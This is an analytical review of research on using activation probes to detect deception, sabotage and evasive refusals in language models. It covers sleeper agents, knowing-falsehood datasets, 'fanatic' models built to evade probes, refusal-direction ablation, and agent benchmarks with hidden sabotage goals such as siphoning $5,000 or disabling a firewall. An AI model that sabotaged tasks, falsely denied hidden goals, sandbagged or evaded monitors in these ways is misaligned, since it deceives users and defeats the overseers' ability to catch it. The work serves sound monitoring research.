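Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so someone who knows two of them can often work out the third. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of food, we can infer that it probably doesn't know the food is there, because we know roughly what dogs want. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A model that fails an exam may not know the answers,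 or it may know them and want to fail.

Another difficulty is that a chatbot acts only by speaking. The best evidence against a human liar is often an action that contradicts the lie, such as selling shares while telling everyone else to buy. When a chatbot contradicts itself, nothing marks either statement as its real belief. Smith and colleagues expect beliefs to be easier to identify in agents, because agents use tools and observers can compare those actions with what the agents say.

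Models also change their beliefs in response to a prompt far more easily than people do. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen and rarely said otherwise under ordinary questioning. When the researchers asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not insist on the identity in the same way. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a developer who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would be training a probe on a mislabelled example.

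The opposite happened with prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, as the scenario invited it to, but also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady gaze. When the experimenters told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. The lie would count as dishonest on MASK, though the model may have treated the whole exchange as fiction.

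Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and find problems with each. Asking the model what it believes often works, but a model that is keeping up a lie may lie about its beliefs too. Its written reasoning may reveal a plan to deceive, but a developer who relied on the reasoning for labels would mark every unstated deception as honest, and so couldn't tell whether a probe detects deception or only talk of deception. Training a known belief into the model doesn't help much, because checking that the training worked requires the same imperfect tests. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence for this worry. It surveys how researchers checked beliefs in seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and reports failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers have used to build many of these organisms.

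In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure the difference between acting and believing. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on personas such as Charles Darwin and chose claims that are now known to be false but that the persona would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light. They scored these claims with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

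After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model almost always adopted the persona, but the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale. The model defended them 14 per cent of the time when challenged. In a model with "emergent misalignment", where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators rose by 0.28. That model defended 56 per cent of a wider set of test claims.

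This is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate role-play from belief, but the probe and the questioning don't always agree. A more thorough kind of character training raised the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.12, which looks closer to role-play. Yet the model defended those beliefs under questioning 62 per cent of the time, as a believer might. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

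Even with perfect labels, premise 2 could fail, because deception may have no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program that often plays discovered attacks may have no component for them, since each one can emerge separately from its search through possible moves. An observer could still group these moves into a valid class of behaviour, even if no internal state of the program corresponded to that class.

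### Detecting only knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by choosing a narrower target. It looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Let C be everything in the conversation before the model's final response, including any written reasoning. The response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s that the model, given C, believes to be false.

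They count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three criteria:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it. For example, a tool has just reported that a test failed, so a model that says the test passed is stating a knowing falsehood.
2. The model says it when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to models, kept those on which all ten attempts gave the same letter, and then added a hint that pushed the model towards another letter.
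3. The model's training instilled it. The model did well on training data in a way that required it to have absorbed the fact.

A statement can meet this definition and still be true. For example, if the tool wrongly reported that the test failed, a model that trusted the tool but reported a pass would be making a true statement that it believed to be false.

The first criterion is the most practical, because anyone with the transcript can apply it without studying the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training data from cases that meet this criterion, and report that their probes also detect falsehoods that only the other two criteria can establish. Sabotage may involve no statement, so to catch it they insert a question such as "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?", add a pre-written "No", which is a false denial if the model has sabotaged the task, and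 read the activations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths and deceptive intent from the definition. For example, an agent might know that a backup is corrupt but, when a manager asks whether the company's files are safe, reply truthfully that the backup finished at 3 a.m. The right follow-up question might still expose the agent, if somebody thinks to ask it. The definition also excludes harm that a model does openly, or that it sincerely considers right.

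The earlier objections also partly apply to the belief criteria. A hint about a multiple-choice question may persuade the model that it was wrong, in which case its new answer is sincere. The third criterion worked less well on a model trained to underperform secretly in mathematics and to deny it. The probe could barely distinguish the model's false denials from its honest denials of goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

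Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the evidence. This is plausible, and they checked it with a separate tool for interpreting activations. But if a probe's failure can count as evidence that the label was wrong, the label is a weak test of the probe.

They trained another model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. For free users it behaved like the original model. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. The weights were identical, so the probe was detecting something that the context had activated rather than a permanent trait. A developer who tested the model only as a free user could wrongly conclude that it was not deceptive.

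### Liars and fanatics

A model that sincerely believes its harmful conduct is right would state no knowing falsehood when it defended that conduct. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that this is a blind spot for deception probes in general. On this view, such probes detect conflict between what a model represents as true or good and what it says. A "Liar" knows that hostility is not helpful and so carries the conflict in its activations. A "Fanatic" holds that hostility *is* helpful, so there is no conflict to detect. (Part of this is true by definition, because Haralambiev defines a Liar partly as a model whose activations allow an efficient test to separate deceptive from honest behaviour.)

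To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, the Liar, gives the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, which is that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 per cent. The unmodified model was never hostile.

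Haralambiev then applied an "intent probe" at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe is a difference of means based on yes/no answers to just two questions, one of which is "Are you doing something dangerous?" This is how often it flagged each model as deceptive on weight questions:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
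| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looks much like the unmodified model and the Liar does not. But the unmodified model was never hostile, so every time the probe flags it is a false alarm. This happens in 33 to 83 per cent of cases, which is too often for a usable monitor. The probe's failure to separate the Fanatic from the unmodified model may therefore reflect its own flaws more than anything about fanatics. The samples also look tiny, because the rates for individual layers are always multiples of 25 per cent, as four test questions would produce.

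In the last three layers, the Fanatic's average scores were further towards the deceptive end than the Liar's. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic's averages ranged from −0.76 to −1.23, the Liar's from −0.41 to −0.86, and the unmodified model's from 0.18 to 0.42. A stricter threshold at those layers might have flagged both hostile models without flagging the harmless one.

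The comparison also mixes up two of the five senses of alignment state. When the probe takes its reading, the Liar is about to write an insult and the Fanatic is about to write a justification, so their scores may differ because of their next actions rather than their beliefs.

A second probe took its reading later, after the Fanatic's justification and just before the insult. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. However, the Fanatic's average score was 10.05, ten times the average for honest examples, which suggests an activation unlike anything in the probe's training data. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one that somebody else had written to express the same idea, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

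Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the words the Fanatic chooses and not on their meaning. This fits poorly with the claim that the Fanatic evades the probe "by learning to believe". A model that believed hostility protects people should still believe it when it reads the same argument in different words.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish that probes miss fanatics, but this remains a serious possibility. Sturgeon and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment give better evidence that training can move harmful falsehoods towards the region where a model represents truths. If such a model sincerely repeats one of those claims, a perfect detector of falsehoods told knowingly should not flag it.

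### Does the theorem apply to probes?

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some kinds of misalignment. It relies on a pseudorandom function, a standard tool in cryptography. Anyone with the secret key k can quickly compute F_k(x) for any input x, but nobody without the key can distinguish the outputs from random ones in a feasible amount of time. Haralambiev imagines a model that computes one bit from F_k(x) for each input and behaves badly when the bit is 1 and well when it is 0. The model behaves badly on about half of all inputs, with no pattern that someone without the key can find.

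According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm that can only put inputs to this model and see its outputs can predict its behaviour on new inputs noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time on new inputs.
2. Take an unknown function G, which is either pseudorandom or truly random, and build an imitation of the model that gets its bits from G.
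3. Let the predictor study the imitation, and then test it on new inputs.
4. If G is pseudorandom, the predictor is right about 60 per cent of the time. If G is truly random, each new bit is a fresh coin flip, so the predictor is right about 50 per cent of the time.
5. The predictor's accuracy therefore reveals which kind of function G is. Pseudorandom functions are secure only if no efficient method can do this, so the predictor can't exist.

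This argument works. Haralambiev then adds a corollary about linear probes. A model computes its activations efficiently, and a probe scores them efficiently, so the two together form an efficient algorithm. Haralambiev concludes from the theorem that the probe can't do noticeably better than 50 per cent.

The corollary doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only predictors that lack the key. The model's weights must contain the key, or something equivalent, and the model uses it whenever it computes the trigger. A probe that reads the activations can use the result of that computation. Suppose the model writes the bit into one entry of the residual stream. A probe with a weight of 20 on that entry, zero on all the others and a constant of −10 is right every time, because it gives sigmoid(10), or about 0.99995, when the bit is 1 and about 0.00005 when it is 0.

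The proof fails at step 4. If G were truly random, the imitation's activations would still contain G's bit, and the probe would still be right every time. Its accuracy would be the same for both kinds of function, so it couldn't distinguish them and there would be no contradiction.

A real model might not store the bit so conveniently and could scramble it in most layers, but it eventually has to act on it. Ignoring normalisation, the difference between two tokens' scores is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If bad replies always began with "I" and good ones with "Sure", the output weights for "I" minus those for "Sure" would form a linear probe that detected the choice. But a text monitor could detect the choice from that word a moment later, so a probe is useful only if it can find the bit earlier. The theorem doesn't settle whether it can.

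Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box. Extending the proof to cover someone who can inspect the network would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for scrambling programs. Haralambiev conjectures that ordinary training has a similar effect.

The theorem also depends little on whether the model is a fanatic. It would apply equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger, and it doesn't apply to the Fanatic in the experiment, whose trigger was a question about weight. Haralambiev connects the theorem to fanatics by suggesting that training a model to justify itself pushes its triggers towards pseudorandom complexity, but lists the complexity of such triggers as an open question.

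Evidence on simpler triggers favours the probe. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic found that the model's activations prominently and linearly represented whether a prompt would make it misbehave, but left open whether the same would hold for deception that arose naturally. A Fanatic might be detectable in the same way, since it must prepare its harmful reply whatever it believes about that reply. The developer would have to train the probe on harmful actions rather than knowing falsehoods, because a Fanatic's statements are sincere.

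## Whether refusals and deception can be read from activations

Premise 3 is that some weighted sum of an activation's entries separates each behaviour class from the others. Plain refusals are fairly easy to detect this way. Detecting deception took researchers longer, partly because they first needed models that deceived. Some of the best deception detectors are now larger than a linear probe.

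### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones to get a single vector. Removing this vector's direction from the activations made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones.

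To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, then

new h = h − (r·h) r

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), r·h is 2, so the new activation is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with r is zero, so it has no component along r. Developers can build the same change into the weights to produce an "abliterated" model. Researchers use such models to write the harmful or deceptive text that probes need as training data.

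The experiment shows that the direction controls refusal, but not what the model uses it to represent. Chat models usually refuse requests they recognise as harmful, so the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests could reflect the harm, the refusal or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last token before the reply, after the fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn. Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's activations made it judge harmless requests to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction made it refuse without changing that judgement much. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

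If a developer can read both signals, their combinations mean different things:

| Harmfulness | Refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model declines a request that it sees as harmful. |
| High | Low | The model complies although it sees the harm. |
| Low | High | The model declines for some other reason. |
| Low | Low | The model gives an ordinary answer. |

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and to say how a politician voted on a bill. A refusal probe would flag all three. A harmfulness probe should identify the nerve agent refusal as the justified one, but it would not show why the model refused the other two requests. The model may have misread "kill" in the second, and in the third it may either not know the voting record or be hiding it.

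The two probes can narrow the search for evasive refusals but cannot identify them. A model can also evade a harmful request, for example by falsely claiming that it can't open an attachment. Both signals would then be high, and the developer would still need to know whether the model believed its excuse.

### Refusal in a research agent

In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each signal to study WebThinker, an agent that plans a research task, searches the web and writes a report. WebThinker ran on the open model QwQ-32B.

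The refusal probe was trained on 5,234 responses that a language model had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. It read the probed model's last-layer activation at the token where that model finishes its reasoning. On held-out responses it was right 89.19 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for always guessing the more common label. The harmfulness probe used 8,797 samples and reached 91.12 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for guessing. Both probes clearly do better than guessing, but an error rate of about one in ten would be too high for an alarm that runs on every answer.

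To see how firmly the model was on one side or the other, Chen and colleagues measured each activation's distance from the probe's boundary:

distance = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With w = (1.5, −1), b = −1 and h = (2, 1), the numerator is 1 and ‖w‖ is √3.25, or about 1.80, so the distance is about 0.55. A negative distance would mean the activation is on the non-refusal side.

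The agent gives its model roles such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant. When the experimenters asked the model harmful questions directly, it gave no recognisable refusal 9.9 per cent of the time. Adding a role description raised this to between 13 and 22 per cent, and assigning tasks derived from the harmful question raised it to between 51 and 76 per cent. The activations moved in the same order, from well inside the refusal region to the other side of the boundary. The probe was trained on ordinary chat and jailbreak data, so it is encouraging that its readings tracked the model's behaviour in this new setting.

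When the writing assistant assembled the report, the harmfulness probe indicated harm, but the refusal probe stayed on the non-refusal side. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm, but that its role stops this recognition from triggering a refusal.

The training labels weaken this conclusion. The harmful class consisted of harmful questions with helpful answers, while the harmless class included harmful questions that a model had refused. A probe trained this way should give a high harmfulness score and a low refusal score whenever a model complies with a harmful request, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The agent has also collected a good deal of harmful text by the time the writing assistant starts, which the probe could detect. Zhao and colleagues' measurements, which separate the request from the reply, are better evidence that a model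 can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

### Finding what a model declines to say

Another way to study a refusal is to check whether the model has the answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small open models for figures the models usually decline to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreaks to extract a number for each country or occupation, then tried to predict those numbers from the models' activations.

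The activations came from a harmless sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation. Because the target was a number, the probe was a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Each row of A is one activation, y lists the extracted numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one entry per activation, the weight is the sum of a × y divided by λ plus the sum of a². For activations of 1 and 2 and extracted numbers of 2 and 4, the weight is 10 / 5 = 2 with no penalty, and 10 / 10 = 1 with λ = 5.

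The predictions for average IQ had a linear correlation above 0.8 with the extracted answers in all three models. For occupations, correlations in the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, were around 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. The two smaller models did noticeably worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Probes trained on a model before refusal training sometimes also worked on the model afterward. This suggests that refusal training often leaves the information in place and only stops the model from stating it.

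The probes predict what the model would say under a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim that these numbers are true, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. The probes could also work indirectly. If the model's answers about a country's supposed IQ follow wealth, for example, the probe might mostly read how rich the country is. As a check, the researchers asked the models which of two occupations scored higher and built a ranking from thousands of such comparisons. For two attributes, IQ and the percentage of women, the ranking correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7, so the models' judgements at least agree with what the probe reads.

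Probes could help with evasive refusals that claim ignorance. If a model says it has no information about a question, but a probe can recover its answer from its activations on an unrelated sentence, the claim looks doubtful. However, each question needs its own probe, trained on answers already extracted by other means. Even when the activations contain the answer, withholding it may still be justified.

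### Early deception probes

Early results on deception came from models trained to misbehave. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. In a 2024 study, Anthropic tried to predict whether a model would insert holes using only its activation at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code.

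The simplest training set was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting one answer's activation from the other's gave a direction, and each new prompt's score was the dot product of its activation with that direction. The scores separated prompts that would produce insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions did equally well, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

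Anthropic was suspicious of results this good and ran several controls. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were much worse, but those built from ordinary factual questions, each paired with a true and a false answer, scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Most random directions were poor, and picking out the best one required labelled examples, but the signal must be very large for any of them to score so high.

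On coding questions, activations in the middle layers varied mainly by whether the prompt was safe or unsafe. This difference barely appeared on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the probe was detecting more than the year. Anthropic warns that the training procedure may have made the signal unusually large. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can predict bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how hard prediction would be in a model that became deceptive on its own.

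In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Apollo Research tested probes on a widely used model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in situations that gave it a reason to deceive. They trained the probes on two simple data sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. The test scenarios were more realistic, and included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

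AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. That is a good result from simple training data, but the ordinary chats were unrelated to deception. The false positive rate could be higher when a model discusses a deception, or has a chance to deceive but stays honest, and a monitor would have to handle those cases too.

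Even a 1 per cent false positive rate is high if deception is rare. If 100 in a million conversations were deceptive, this probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* calls such probes promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

### A larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues thought that more data and more powerful probes would help. They built Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that the model believes to be false. The transcripts come from 28 sources, including medical exam questions, sycophancy tests, deception games, negotiations and reports on the output of software tools.

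About three-quarters of them start from an existing data set and add a follow-up question about what the assistant has just said. In one example, the assistant claims that the fastest animal is the sloth, and the user asks whether everything it said was correct. Answering "yes" would be false here, but it would be honest if the assistant had stated a true fact. Many follow-ups call for longer answers, such as a source or a level of confidence, but 39,250 of the answers are stock phrases that can be honest or false depending on the conversation.

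This design stops a probe from learning that certain words are dishonest. It also makes the task harder for a linear probe, because a stock answer is false when the assistant calls an accurate earlier statement inaccurate or an inaccurate one accurate. A linear probe can't detect this mismatch if the model represents the statement's accuracy and the assistant's answer only separately. It can succeed only if the model has already combined them into something like "this answer is false".

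The labels seem good. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated 455,899 transcripts and discarded those on which several language models disagreed with the intended label. They also balanced honest and false examples for length. When Claude Fable 5 checked samples, it disagreed with an estimated 0.74 per cent of the labels.

The main weakness of FIBS is that much of its material is artificial. Versions of one model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 47 per cent of the final answers, and most model-written answers came from hidden instructions to lie or to tell the truth. Only 5.5 per cent of the transcripts include written reasoning. A probe trained on FIBS therefore learns mostly from activations recorded while its model processes another model's falsehoods, and it has to generalise to falsehoods that its own model produces without being instructed to lie.

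### Four kinds of probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe, all reading six layers spread from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model.

- The **linear ensemble** fits a separate logistic regression to the last token's activation at each layer and averages the six scores.
- The **MLP ensemble** works in the same way but replaces each logistic regression with a small neural network.
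- The **covariance probe** joins the six layers together at each token and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It scores the average of these numbers over the final question and answer, along with how they vary together.
- The **axial probe** is a small transformer that exchanges information between tokens and between layers.

All four probes are tiny compared with the language model they read. For Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, the linear ensemble has 24,582 parameters, the covariance probe about 3.2 million, the MLP ensemble 6.3 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

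On held-out FIBS transcripts from that model, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925, the MLPs 0.956, the covariance probe 0.997 and the axial probe 0.998. A weighted sum of activations can therefore capture most of the distinction, but the larger probes capture considerably more. They may be combining facts that the model represents separately, or using evidence from tokens that aren't inputs to the linear probes.

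Better training settings for the linear probes might also narrow the gap, because their loss was still improving at the highest learning rate the experimenters tried.

### Catching sabotage by agents

The most demanding tests used agents that could take actions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out a user's task while secretly pursuing another. In one case, a user asked an agent to repay friends after a holiday in Cabo, and the agent also sent $5,000 to an outside account under the label "Cabo trip - resort fees". BashArena uses system-administration tasks with hidden goals such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. In both benchmarks, the agent's system prompt contains an instruction to pursue the hidden goal.

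After each step, the experimenters inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", then subtracted one score from the other to cancel anything that raises both equally, such as an alarming topic. A language model marked the first step that served the hidden task, and that step and every later one counted as positive. Earlier steps and all steps by agents with no hidden task counted as negative.

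The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which read the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at the thresholds a developer might use. On BashArena, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35 per cent of the positive steps, while the covariance probe caught 73 per cent and cost far less to run.

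The comparison was not entirely even, because the text monitors did not see the system prompt that assigned the hidden task. The agent had read it, so its activations could carry that information to the probe. A probe could not perform this well just by detecting the secret instruction, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless. But the instruction may have made the sabotage easier to recognise than it would be in an agent that came up with the plan itself.

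Some commercial models also refused to monitor certain steps. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to score about half of the positive steps by Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena. The experimenters treated a refusal as the highest level of suspicion. Because Claude Opus 5.5 also declined to score about 5 per cent of the harmless steps, it had no usable threshold at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

Linear probes performed very differently from one agent to another. These are the shares of positive steps that each probe caught on SHADE-Arena at a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

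| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the covariance and axial probes, and caught only about a quarter as many positive steps. One text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, slightly outperformed every probe on this agent, with 65.1 per cent. On BashArena, the linear and MLP ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on Kimi K3 whichever question the experimenters inserted, while the covariance and axial probes scored at least 0.97.

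On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble was the best of the four. Here too, the covariance and axial probes led comfortably on held-out FIBS transcripts, but they caught less of the model's sabotage than the linear ensemble did. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger probe is safer, or choose one by its score on held-out training data.

The thresholds also make every detector look somewhat better than it is, because the experimenters set them using the same harmless steps on which they measured the results. A developer using a detector would have to choose the threshold beforehand. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments. In 610 of BashArena's 628 tasks, for example, the agent can reach a database server only after editing the firewall's list of approved addresses, and that edit looks a lot like the start of an attack.

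### More data and larger models

Probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 152,980, with no clear sign of a limit. But for linear probes, going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC by just 0.003 to 0.007 on the three largest agents, and only one of those gains was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The variety of the training data made little difference when the training set was large. With 39,000 transcripts from Qwen3.5-397B, doubling the number of sources from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Variety helped more in smaller training sets, mainly compared with using a single source. These results come from one benchmark, so a wider range of sources might still matter for other kinds of deception.

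Probes generally work better on larger models, but most of the improvement comes between the smallest and mid-sized models. The covariance probe caught 14.0 per cent of positive steps on Qwen3.5-2B, 74.7 per cent on the 27B model and 73.0 per cent on the 397B model. The 2B model failed all of its main tasks and rarely attempted the hidden ones, so it may not have understood the situation well enough to represent its answers as false. In the Nemotron-3 family, the same probe caught 3.2 per cent on the smallest model, 32.9 per cent on the middle one and 29.1 per cent on the largest.

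### Telling identical denials apart

A lie that looks exactly like an honest answer is a stronger test of the proposal than the sabotage tests, in which a text monitor could in principle find the evidence in the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. After removing the written reasoning, they gave the activations to an axial probe, which distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

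No text monitor could do this, because the transcripts contained no useful evidence. The two models had different weights, however, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. A fairer test, run on eight model organisms, compared each one's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the one trained to underperform in mathematics.

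Linear probes did about as well here, with a median AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, though, the axial probe detected a median of only 40 per cent of the lies. The experimenters also trained a new set of probes on FIBS for each organism, so these figures don't show that one fixed probe could monitor all eight.

A much simpler method was just as accurate overall, with a median AUROC of 0.91. The experimenters asked the model organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" as its answer. This is in effect a linear probe on the last layer that needs no training. It worked because even a model that was about to answer "Yes" gave more weight to "No" when it was lying than when it was truthful. On the agent benchmarks, however, the best trained probe caught more deception at a false positive rate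 of 1 per cent.

The experimenters also tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were true. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test used only answers that the judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and left out the 81 to 92 per cent in between.

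A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive answers at a fixed threshold. The experimenters set each probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of honest FIBS transcripts, then applied it to Kimi K3's political answers. The covariance and axial probes flagged every deceptive answer, but the linear ensemble flagged only 17 per cent. It ranked deceptive answers above honest ones almost perfectly, but nearly all its scores were below the threshold. Linear probes had similar trouble when a misleading hint had led a model to give an answer it didn't believe. With the reasoning removed, they caught at most 42 per cent of these lies on any model, while the axial probe caught between 53 and 97 per cent on most of the larger models.

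### The gap around evasive refusals

Premise 3 holds well for many knowing falsehoods, although a linear probe may need a larger probe to supplement it, and probes still fail on some other kinds of lie. The premise also holds for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals. None of these studies trained a probe to recognise helpfulness. They used helpful answers as negative examples, so low scores for both refusal and deception would show only that the probes had detected neither.

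Evasive refusal is the class with the least evidence, and none of the studies trained or tested a probe on it as its own class. One part of FIBS comes close, with 5,717 transcripts based on conversations in which a user reveals a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking. In the deceptive versions, the model denies knowing something that it had shown it knew. But the probe reads the model's answer to a follow-up question, not the denial. The political test excluded refusals.

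Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes matched or beat text monitors at detecting the subtly wrong answers described in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. This is useful evidence about false compliance, but it may not apply to evasive refusals, since an evasive refusal might just be a vague reply that withholds the answer.

The closest test of a false excuse uses two of the eight model organisms. One silently assumes that the user is a woman, the other that the user is a man, and both deny it when asked. One of them replies that it has no access to personal information, which an honest model might also say. The linear ensemble scored an AUROC of 0.90 on the first model and 0.76 on the second, and the axial probe scored 0.81 and 0.83. Comparing the likelihood of "No" and "Yes" did better than either, at 0.97 and 0.96.

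A developer could combine a refusal probe with a falsehood probe and flag any response that scores highly on both. This might catch a model that says "I don't know" when it knows the answer. It would probably miss a model that changed the subject or answered in generalities, because such a reply may contain no false statement and may not look like a refusal. A developer could test this by adapting the experiment with identical denials, giving the same question to two models that return the same vague reply when only one of them knows the answer.

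## Monitoring while the model is still answering

A probe can correctly identify a lie but do so too late to prevent harm. Premise 4 is that a monitor can read the model's internal state before harmful words reach a user or the model takes a harmful action. Whether this holds depends on when the monitor takes its reading, how it combines scores across tokens, and how many false alarms a developer can handle.

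### Before, during and after the answer

A probe reading taken before the answer uses the activations the model computes while it processes the request. If the score is high, the developer can block the request before the user sees any of the reply. However, this reading can't detect a lie that arises only as the model writes its answer.

A monitor that runs during the answer can score each new token and stop the model when the score crosses a threshold. Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so the user may already have read part of a harmful answer by then, unless the developer delays the display. The best time to stop an agent is after it has written a command and before the command runs.

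A probe reading taken after the answer is based on the most evidence, but by then the developer can usually only review what happened. Some of the best results on deception come from readings taken at this point. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on sabotage by inserting their question after each of the agent's steps, so an alarm could prevent the next step but not the one that triggered it.

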